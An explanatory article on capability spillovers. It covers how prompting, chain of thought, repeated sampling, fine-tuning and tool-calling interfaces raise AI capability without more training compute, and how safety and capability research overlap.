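# How AI work that does not scale models still makes them more capable

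## What counts as a capability spillover

A capability spillover is an increase in what AI systems can do that comes from work done for another purpose, such as safety or measurement, or from work on how a model is used rather than on its scale. Most accounts of progress in AI focus on scale, meaning that developers train larger neural networks on more data with more computing power (training compute), and the networks improve at nearly everything. But a company can also make its system more capable without training a new network, by finding better instructions for the old one or connecting it to a search engine. Some of the techniques behind such gains came from researchers who wanted to make AI safer, or only to find out what it could do. People still disagree about whether those researchers should worry about this side effect, and the dispute depends on a few terms that people often confuse.

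### From training to use

The dispute mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and largest stage, they feed a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model. If someone types a question into a base model, it may answer, or it may continue with five more questions, because a page that opens with one question often goes on to others. The base model has learned many facts and techniques, but it does not reliably answer the person typing.

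The model acquires the habit in post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, reasoner or agent. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Hendrycks (2025) describes the procedure in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook from the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation he directs. The developer collects pairs of responses from the model, and people (or other AI systems) mark which response in each pair they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

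A finished model does nothing until a program sends it text, called the prompt. The program, called the scaffold or harness, also carries out any actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. Suppose a user wants the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin tomorrow. The model's weights don't contain tomorrow's fares, so the scaffold includes in the prompt a description of a fare-search tool and the format for requesting a search. The model writes a line in that format, which is a tool call. The scaffold reads the line, sends a request to the railway's API (application programming interface, a defined way for one program to request something from another) and adds the reply to the model's input so that the model can answer. When this loop runs for many steps towards a goal, with each result added to the model's input, the model and scaffold together make an agent. Developers also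 sell access to their models through APIs, so outsiders can write scaffolds for a model without access to its weights.

Performance can change at each of these points while training compute stays the same. For example, a model may fail a problem when the prompt asks for only the answer, but solve it when the prompt asks for the working. Latent ability is what a trained model can do under some input, or after light further training, but does not do by default. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the performance someone has obtained and the best that could be obtained. The gap is hard to measure because nobody observes that best directly. To compare such improvements with scaling, researchers sometimes convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given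 the same improvement. A prompt with a gain of 5 improves the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

The difference between having an ability and showing it also explains how two passages in the textbook can both be true. In one, Hendrycks writes that RLHF mostly leaves a model's underlying capabilities and knowledge unchanged. A few pages later, he offers RLHF as a safety technique that made language models more capable. The later passage is about completing tasks that a user specifies, and a model can get much better at that without learning any new facts. A gain counts as a spillover whether it added an ability or uncovered one, because a system affects the world through what it does when people use it.

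### Four routes

The most familiar route is adoption, in which other developers use a published method in their own systems. Its creators may have wanted only to fix a fault. If the fix also improves performance on ordinary tasks, other developers will adopt it for that reason, whether or not they share the original purpose.

An interface can make a model more capable without changing it, by giving it something to act on, such as a browser, a file system or a company's booking software. For example, a model that can already write a correct search query can do much more when a program runs the query than when the query only appears in a chat window.

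Information about what models can do is harder to trace. Developers learn from test results which weaknesses remain and which goals are within reach. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, observe that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal concrete and draw large communities to it. They wanted to encourage people to build safety benchmarks, but a benchmark of programming skill draws researchers to improve that skill in the same way.

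Investment is the loosest of the four. Better products attract attention and money, which pay for more research of every kind. A commenter under the forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* sees this as the main danger, because people who see promise in a result found companies and launch products, and the resulting competition pushes everyone to look for further capabilities. This probably happens, but it is hard to attribute to any single piece of work. An effective public warning about powerful AI might also attract investors, though few people would call the warning capabilities research.

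RLHF is one of four kinds of work that show how the routes combine. It can spread through adoption, since any developer with a base model and some raters can copy it. It can also attract investment, since an assistant that follows instructions is easier to sell. The first good results also gave developers information, because they showed that base models could do more than they displayed.

A browsing tool is mainly an interface. Hendrycks counts the ability to do tasks that involve browsing the internet as a general capability, and he gives a similar case as an example of a spillover. Researchers trained models to consult external databases so that they would state fewer falsehoods, but such models may also gain knowledge or reason over longer spans. Competitors can also copy a tool's design, and customers will pay for it.

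A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help with something like a cyber-attack or the making of a pathogen. The obvious route for spillover is information, since the developer learns from the result what the model can do, and so does everyone else if the result is published. Adoption is easier to overlook. Hendrycks notes that such evaluations are highly sensitive to the details of prompts and test construction. A careful tester therefore has to write good prompts and perhaps a good scaffold, and other people can reuse both for ordinary work.

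A purely theoretical result may not make models more capable by any of these routes, at least for some time. The same commenter lists research that does not apply to existing models among the safer kinds. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper on AI and its societal context, answers a questionnaire about its own possible harms and concedes only that it hastens AI in the way any comprehensive model of society might. Authors judge their own work leniently, but such a paper seems unlikely to help an engineer build a stronger model. Someone may later find a practical use for a theorem, which would then spread by adoption like any other method.

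### The counterfactual test

Whether a piece of work made much difference to capabilities depends on what would have happened without it. Even if the work went into a more capable system, somebody else might have done it a month later. *Deconfusing* frames this comparison as a question for the researcher: how much effort will go into exploiting the technique for capabilities, and how do the results compare with a world in which the researcher does not publish?

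The spillover from a piece of work is T₀ − T₁, where T₁ is the date at which some ability arrives given the work and T₀ is the date at which it would have arrived without it. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in March that two other laboratories would have reached by September, and every later system uses it. The spillover is six months on that one technique, and less on AI as a whole if the field was waiting for chips anyway. It doesn't include everything those later systems do, because they would have had the method by September without the team. If no other group would have tried the idea for five years, even a modest technique may have a big effect.

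T₀ depends heavily on the size of the overhang, meaning ability that existing models or resources would allow but that nobody has used yet. When many companies are already looking for that ability, the first to find it moves the date very little.

*Deconfusing* applies the test to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and separates small improvements to existing designs from the discovery of a new kind of design. It expects most interpretability research to be poor at producing small improvements, because engineers already run through experiments faster than the tools can help. Tools that visualise training are a counterexample, because they shorten each experiment. The post is less certain about new designs, and considers a scenario in which interpretability proves so productive that the rest of the field rushes into it, though even then the acceleration may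 be smaller than it looks. These are guesses from someone who disclaims expertise, but they show why the question needs a separate answer for each technique. A claim that spillovers shorten timelines (the expected time until AI reaches some stated high level of ability) depends on adding up many such comparisons, and in each comparison one of the two dates cannot be observed.

### Differential progress

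A project that brings some ability forward is not necessarily a mistake, because it may also make AI safer. To weigh the two effects, Hendrycks argues in his textbook that research should lower the overall level of risk compared with the most likely alternatives. Showing that the work reduces a particular hazard is not enough, because many general improvements do that too. A more accurate system, for example, makes fewer mistakes, including harmful ones. He calls his approach differential technological development, the attempt to speed up safety features and slow down more dangerous ones. He also argues that general progress alone would not make AI safe, because some problems do not shrink with scale, such as adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

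Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier set out how to apply the idea, under the name capabilities externalities. Suppose two attempts to improve model A produce models B and C. B scores higher than A on a safety measure and the same on general tasks, while C scores higher on both. B is the clearer gain, because C's extra general ability could help or harm. They ask researchers to report how any method affects both the safety measure and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a system was trained on. Detection tends to improve as image classifiers become more accurate, so a team can announce safety progress when it has only trained a better classifier. Differential progress means detecting anomalies better than this trend predicts for a classifier of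 the same accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the goal, loosely, as a better safety-capabilities ratio. Taken literally, a ratio would give an infinite score to a project with almost no safety benefit and no spillover, ranking it above one that removed a serious hazard while bringing some ability forward by a week. It makes more sense to subtract the acceleration, multiplied by some weight, from the safety gained. But somebody has to choose the weight, and people who disagree about how dangerous faster progress is will choose very different ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise more cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether, which removes the need to agree on a weight but may rule out some useful safety work.

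### Can the two kinds of work be told apart?

All of this assumes that a result can be divided into safety and capability, which many people doubt. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both ends, defines capabilities work as enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and aligned with human values. Reliability fits both definitions, because an assistant that fails less often can do more. The two are even harder to separate if alignment means getting a system to do what people want, because people want competent help and training on their preferences will tend to produce it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a proposal for a fund to support alignment research, calls capability and alignment "not canonically distinguishable".

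Safety and capabilities can overlap to different degrees, and the degree can be measured. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it for benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They put the scores of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability tests into a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then extracted the first principal component, PC₁, the direction along which the models differ most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between that score and the score on each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher always means safer.

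TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated with general capability at 81%, and MT-Bench, a test of helpful conversation, at 79%. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so by this measure both safety benchmarks look like capability tests. Three tests of social bias had correlations between −40% and 40%, which Ren and colleagues treat as low. For sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's own opinion back, the correlation was −67%, meaning that the more capable models behaved worse. The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. For calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, one common measure correlated with accuracy at 20% across chat models, and another, the Brier score, at 96%.

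These figures show that the overlap is a matter of degree, but not how much any given project spills over. A correlation across models means that more capable models tend to score higher on a benchmark, not that a method which raises the score makes a model more capable. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence comes partly from the people who proposed the rule, since Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote *Safetywashing*. In the textbook, Hendrycks gives the more direct example of image classifiers, which years of work made more resistant to many kinds of adversarial attack without a corresponding rise in overall accuracy.

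*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* proposes a fund that would score work from 0 to 1 by its correlation with the capabilities component that Ren and colleagues describe, and pay only for projects that score below a ceiling. That seems a reasonable way to act on a difference of degree, although a research proposal lacks the scores from dozens of models that are available for a benchmark.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who tries hard. This is a persuasive account of what each field has to prove, but alignment research may still make models more capable. Before claiming that a model cannot be made to help with a cyber-attack, a tester has to try hard to make it help, and the most effective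 prompts and tools may also improve the model's performance on harmless tasks.

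## Getting more out of a trained model: prompts, sampling and fine-tuning

Ordinary prompts often get worse results from a model than it can produce. A base model only continues the text in its prompt, and its training data ranges from careful proofs to rushed homework. If the text so far looks like a weak student's work, the most likely next line is one a weak student would write, mistakes included. A correct answer is the most likely continuation only when the text so far resembles text in which correct answers usually follow.

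Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested translation prompts on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They point out that a language model's output reflects all the ways any writer might continue a prompt. When a prompt began "Translate French to English" and gave a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence. They tried a prompt in which a "masterful French translator" supplies the English. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 18.7 with OpenAI's original prompt to 32.9. But a bare layout, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" before the blank, scored 33.3. Praising the translator apparently did little more than make it clear that a translation came next.

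Telling a model to act as an expert helps later models even less. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reports a test of six language models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. The instruction gave no consistent gain in accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Post-training has probably already made competent answers the default in these models.

A tiny change to the text can still greatly affect a base model's accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the response from Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and let the model write the rest. The two tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) were a full stop with a blank line, and the word "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%.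 A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

The word "okay" contains no mathematics or instruction, but it opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's training data. To check that this caused the word's effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the training. When responses began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while the model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4%. On one factorisation problem, the model trained on the unedited data followed "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets.

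### Worked examples in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt in a fixed layout, followed by the new problem and a blank for its answer. The model continues the pattern, so it answers in the same layout. The weights don't change, but every request needs a longer input. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that worked examples made a request between 5 and 50 times as expensive to run in three cases they examined.

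Reynolds and McDonell argue that the model mostly doesn't learn the task from the examples in a prompt, at least in cases like translation, because nobody could learn French from ten sentences. On their account, the examples show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Adding one example to the bare French–English layout lowered the score from 33.3 to 27.6, because GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. With ten examples, the score returned to 33.4.

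### Chain of thought

The examples in a prompt usually give only a question and its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working in between. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the text works out that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before it states the answer. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and correctly answered 9.

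Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight such examples and tried them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

The gain makes sense because a model performs one pass through its network for each token it produces. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must work out the whole solution in a single pass. If it writes down an intermediate result first, later passes can use that result as input, much as a person doing long division refers back to earlier steps on paper.

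Wei and colleagues also tested why working helps, using LaMDA, a smaller Google model, and found that the benefit came from meaningful steps written before the answer. LaMDA scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included working. To test whether the extra tokens helped just by giving the model more computation, they replaced the working with a row of dots, and the score was 6.4%. To test whether working helped only by helping the model access relevant knowledge, they put it after the answer, and the score was 6.1%. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, though equations did help on simpler problems.

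The method gave little benefit, or made results worse, in models with fewer than about 100 billion weights, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. It hardly helped with problems that needed only one step. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one co-author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors failed to write any prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third succeeded. The two failures alone would have suggested that the models lacked the ability.

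### Repeated sampling and selection

A model usually chooses each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A user can take advantage of this by asking many times. Suppose a model solves a particular problem in a fraction p of its attempts. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

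1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5% and k = 20, this comes to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) traces it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. It became standard through HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI released with its code-writing model Codex. To estimate pass@k with less noise, OpenAI generated n answers to each problem, with n larger than k, and counted how many passed the tests (c). The estimate for each problem is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain at least one success, which equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

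The simpler formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with a benchmark average can give a badly wrong result. A model that always solves the same one in twenty problems and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but its score is still 5% after twenty attempts at each problem.

Even when a correct answer is somewhere among the twenty, the user still has to find it. Choosing one at random brings the chance back down to 5%. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, which works when the model's mistakes differ from one another and fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. An automatic test, such as running a program against known inputs and outputs, can pick out a correct answer even if it appears only once. With twenty attempts, the chance of ending up with the right answer is roughly as follows:

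| Method of choosing | Correct in 5% of attempts; one mistake appears in 30%, others are rare | Correct in 40% of attempts; no single mistake appears in more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 40% |
| Majority vote | under 5% | over 95% |
| Error-free automatic test | 64% | over 99% |

Few tests are free of errors, and even small error rates matter a lot when correct answers are rare. If a test accepts every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones, then at p = 5% about half the answers it accepts are wrong, and the chance of finishing with a correct one falls from 64% to about 45%.

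Majority voting over chains of thought is called self-consistency. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts how it improved on ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping the most consistent answer. For problems without an automatic test, developers can train another model, a verifier, to rate the candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which a verifier rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used to train the original model, but the method multiplied the compute needed to produce each answer by about 200.

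Agreement between a model's answers can be a good guide to their accuracy when the right answers aren't known. Wang and colleagues chose their two opening tokens by sampling 16 answers per problem for each candidate opening and picking the opening whose answers agreed most. For Olmo, this choice came within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings. The result depends on mistakes varying from one answer to the next, because a model that kept making the same mistake would also give answers that agree.

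### Longer reasoning at run time

Repeated sampling uses extra computation for separate attempts. A model can also use it for one long attempt, in which later steps build on earlier ones or correct them. The model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens of it, before giving a final answer. Some products show only the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a Chinese reasoning model, notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model goes back over something it wrote earlier. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) stresses that the long working in such models comes from specialised training, whereas earlier models needed a prompt to produce it.

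Longer answers take more computation. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) puts the extra computation for "thinking" modes, which produce such answers, at 3 to 10 times the ordinary amount.

It is less clear how much length itself contributes. *Harnessing Chain-of-Thought Metadata for Task Routing and Adversarial Prompt Detection* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which longer reasoning improved performance even when it added no new information. The experiment with dots and the results from Olmo suggest otherwise. The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's average response from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but other openings produced responses about twice that length and scored below the model's default. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length, "Okay" stayed ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Longer responses seem to give a model more room to reason, but they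 don't ensure that it reasons well.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A developer collects prompts with good responses and continues training the model on them, which makes similar responses more likely. The new model then responds this way without examples in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for the improvements they surveyed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

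Fine-tuning can work with a small number of examples. *LIMA* proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training, and that later training mostly teaches it what form its responses should take, so a small set of examples should be enough. The post-training researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects discusses *LIMA* in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, agreeing that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially but warning that the improvement often appears on narrow tests of chat quality and does not always carry over to harder tasks. The researcher's own team raised the average score of one small open model from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training, while leaving most of its earlier training unchanged.

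Fine-tuning can also make a prompt more effective. Yaron and colleagues tested whether a model with 3.8 billion weights gave answers faithful to a supplied document. Fine-tuning alone added little to its score, but fine-tuning combined with a prompt for checking claims against the document added 17.7 points. They work for the company that built the model, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, it makes sense that a small model might need training on a procedure before it can follow it reliably.

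Developers can also train a model without writing out good responses. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model produces its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that succeed. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a few thousand such problems can raise mathematics scores far above what developers had achieved with millions of written solutions. It presents this as evidence that training mainly draws out abilities the model already had, though this interpretation is disputed.

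### From a prompting trick to a training target

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and within five years developers were training models to use it. GPT-3 was released in mid-2020. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, writes in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people independently came up with chain of thought several times within two months of the release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3.

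Reynolds and McDonell name some of the early users. Zachary Robertson wrote about a dialogue that guided GPT-3 through mathematics in steps, and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid did something similar in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Their own paper, from February 2021, replaced the human guide with a fixed line, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In one of its examples, GPT-3 has to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. It writes out some steps but arrives at 27 instead of the correct answer, 81.

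That example fits Christiano's explanation that the trick did not spread at once because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method did not work very well yet. Researchers were also approaching the same idea in other ways. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work by Nye and colleagues in which models wrote intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving programs. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues reported large gains on standard benchmarks with several big models. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough, without worked examples.

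*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, cites the delay as evidence that secrecy can slow AI progress. It says the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small group around AI Dungeon, and that laboratories started training models to use it once it became public. The post claims the delay slowed progress "drastically", but a commenter asked why anyone should believe that.

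The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we consider separately when chain of thought was discovered and when developers took it seriously. So many people found it that the idea would have appeared at about the same time without any one of them. The 2022 paper may have led developers to take the idea seriously sooner, because it showed how much chain of thought improved large models. Without the paper, a delay of months seems more likely than one of years, because many people already knew the trick and models were improving fast, but nobody can check this.

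*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers trained the behaviour into models by fine-tuning them on chains of thought. They also passed the skill to much smaller models by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. This weakened the earlier rule that only very large models benefit from chains of thought. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, followed in late 2024. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) lists the systems that came soon after, including QwQ and Marco-o1 from Alibaba and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

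In DeepSeek's experiments, the prompt to reason became part of training. For a trial model called R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* explains that a fixed instruction told the model to reason in a set format, and that the model was rewarded for accurate answers and for keeping to the format. Its responses grew longer and its scores rose during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on selected long chains of thought, a step called a "cold start".

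Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on mathematics problems. This raised the probability of an effective opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo, and from 4% to 58% in the larger Qwen3-14B. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens of a response and were similar after that, given the same preceding text. Supplying the opening to the untrained Olmo improved it about as much as 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The runs lasted only 300 steps, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so longer training may well do more than change how an answer begins.

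Other prompting and sampling methods have also been built into training. After someone finds a prompt or procedure that gets better outputs from an existing model, a developer runs it on a large scale, keeps the best outputs and trains a model to produce them without it. Post-training on instructions and responses now does part of what worked examples in the prompt used to do. Repeated sampling with an automatic test is now also used in reinforcement learning, where the developer samples several answers to each problem, marks them with the test and makes the successful ones more likely. At run time, twenty attempts and a perfect test raise a 5% success rate to 64%. Training is meant to raise the 5% itself, so that the user needs neither the extra attempts nor the test.

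This makes a spillover harder to measure afterwards. If a prompt adds nothing to a new model, the trick may have been useless, or developers may already have trained the behaviour into the model. Even a comparison with a base model no longer fully isolates the effect of later training, because the later stages of Olmo's base training included synthetic reasoning examples, before any reinforcement learning.

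### What explicit prompting still adds

Telling a model to think step by step now adds little if the model was trained for mathematics. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K. Mathstral, a mathematics model, scored 83.8% given only the problem and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step" added. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, gained much more, rising from 67.3% to 81.4%.

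Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score. Its best result with examples from the benchmark's own training set was 74.2%, almost ten points below its score with no examples. Examples that Mathstral had written itself did much less harm. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's examples distract the model by making it copy an unfamiliar style. The scoring method can also cause part of the drop. Qwen2.5-7B, the third model, scored 3.0% with one example when a simple program looked for the answer in a fixed format, and 86.9% when the testers asked the model to restate its answer.

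Studies of larger models broadly agree, with some dissent. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that better worked examples sometimes helped, as with Qwen2.5-72B on competition mathematics, but gave strong models little or no improvement over asking the question without examples. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, however, found that worked examples improved reasoning models' performance and reduced overthinking, although DeepSeek's researchers had worried that the examples would impair such models.

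Rudyk and colleagues compared six older and newer models from three families on 218 Python programming tasks. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, or made its results worse, while Qwen models kept benefiting from worked examples. None of the six was a reasoning model, and all were old by the time the study appeared in 2026, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of how current systems behave. The gains from elaborate prompting may also have started shrinking earlier than most people assume. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) repeated some chain-of-thought experiments, and its largest improvement across all models combined was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant.

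But the effect persists in some cases. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. Most of the open models lost between 14 and 27 points at a level that required answers in a strict data format. They lost points because they often failed to produce a valid answer after writing out their reasoning, so the drop is very weak evidence about their spatial reasoning. For Mistral-7B, the share of responses in valid format fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

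Yaron and colleagues used a prompt that directed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model near the frontier of its time, to check its claims before answering. They report that the prompt raised the model's score from 88.3% to 93.3% on 100 questions about supplied documents. That is a difference of about five questions, too few to put much weight on.

Prompts may still help more when they contain specific knowledge. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) followed a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that improve scores. By the end, the prompts were about twice as long and had gone from stating the task to explaining how to do it. For algebra, they included techniques such as Eisenstein's criterion, which shows that certain polynomials cannot be factored. They also included warnings about formatting errors in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and instructions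 for what to do when the statement to be proved was false.

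## Tool interfaces: how a system that writes text comes to act

A language model only produces text, however good the prompt, so a scaffold has to carry out any action the text describes. A tool call is also text, so developers could add tools to existing models.

### One tool call, step by step

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the process used with the company's current models. The developer first gives each tool a name, such as `get_weather`, an explanation of what it does and when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. The schema lists the inputs and specifies what each must be, such as a number or one of a few fixed words. The scaffold includes these descriptions in the prompt, so they take up room in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once), and the developer pays for them as input.

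The model then writes either an answer or a tool call. A call names a tool and gives its inputs, usually in JSON, a common plain-text format for labelled data. The call has no effect outside the model until the developer's program reads it and runs the matching code, which might query a weather service or do a calculation. The program then sends the model a second request with the original prompt, the call and the result. An identifier links each result to its call, because one response can contain several calls. The model now writes a final answer or another call, and the process repeats as long as the task requires.

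The program can check a call before running it. OpenAI offers a strict setting for supported schemas that ensures the inputs in a call always fit the schema. This prevents malformed requests but not mistaken ones, such as a refund for the wrong customer's order, which can still fit the schema. The program can also check permissions, for example by asking the user to confirm before it sends an email.

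Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a small date program fails one of its tests, and to fix it. The scaffold offers tools for running tests, reading a file and replacing a line. The calls might go like this:

| Step | Call written by the model | Text returned by the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `run_tests("test_dates.py")` | 5 passed, 1 failed: `is_leap(1900)` gave True, expected False |
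| 2 | `read_file("dates.py")` | Line 1: `def is_leap(year):` Line 2: `return year % 4 == 0` |
| 3 | `replace_line("dates.py", 2, "return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)")` | Line 2 replaced, no syntax errors |
| 4 | `run_tests("test_dates.py")` | 6 passed |

At the fifth step, the model writes a message with no tool call, explaining that the function had wrongly counted 1900 as a leap year. The scaffold shows this message to the user.

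The model learned the rule about century years in training, and a chatbot without tools could have suggested the same line if the user had pasted in the function. With the tools, the model could fetch the function on its own, see which case failed and confirm that the change worked. At step 4, the model's only record of the earlier steps is their text, which the scaffold includes in the input again.

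### From a text browser to built-in tool calls

An early system of this kind came out of research on truthfulness. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected GPT-3 to the live web through a text-only browser. They thank the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy.

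At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, part of the current page and some other information. It had to respond with one of a fixed set of commands, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The next step began with a new summary, and the model lost anything the new summary left out. GPT-3 could not use the browser at first because it had never seen the format of the commands, so Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and used most of them to train a reward model, as in RLHF.

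The quotations were meant to help raters judge whether an answer was true. Checking a paragraph about economics from scratch takes expertise, but a rater can see fairly easily whether the quoted sources support it. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Part of this came from selection rather than the browser, since raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same browsing model 68% of the time.

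WebGPT also gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but it sometimes relied on unreliable sources. Based on one such source, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations, but *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used at most six worked examples in a prompt. Each example repeated a cycle of a line of reasoning, an action and its result, and the model continued the pattern. At each step, a ReAct agent can either take an action that affects the outside world or write any text, which the paper calls a thought. A thought changes nothing outside, but it stays in the input and can guide later moves.

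Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM three simple actions for looking things up in Wikipedia and submitting an answer, with mixed results. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, PaLM scored 25.7% with actions alone and 27.4% with ReAct, which combines actions with reasoning. Chain of thought scored 29.4% without access to Wikipedia. On FEVER, a benchmark for checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought scored 56.3%.

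Yao and colleagues also read samples of failed attempts at HotpotQA. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Combining the methods gave the best scores. For instance, when ReAct ran out of steps, the system fell back on a majority vote over chains of thought, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%.

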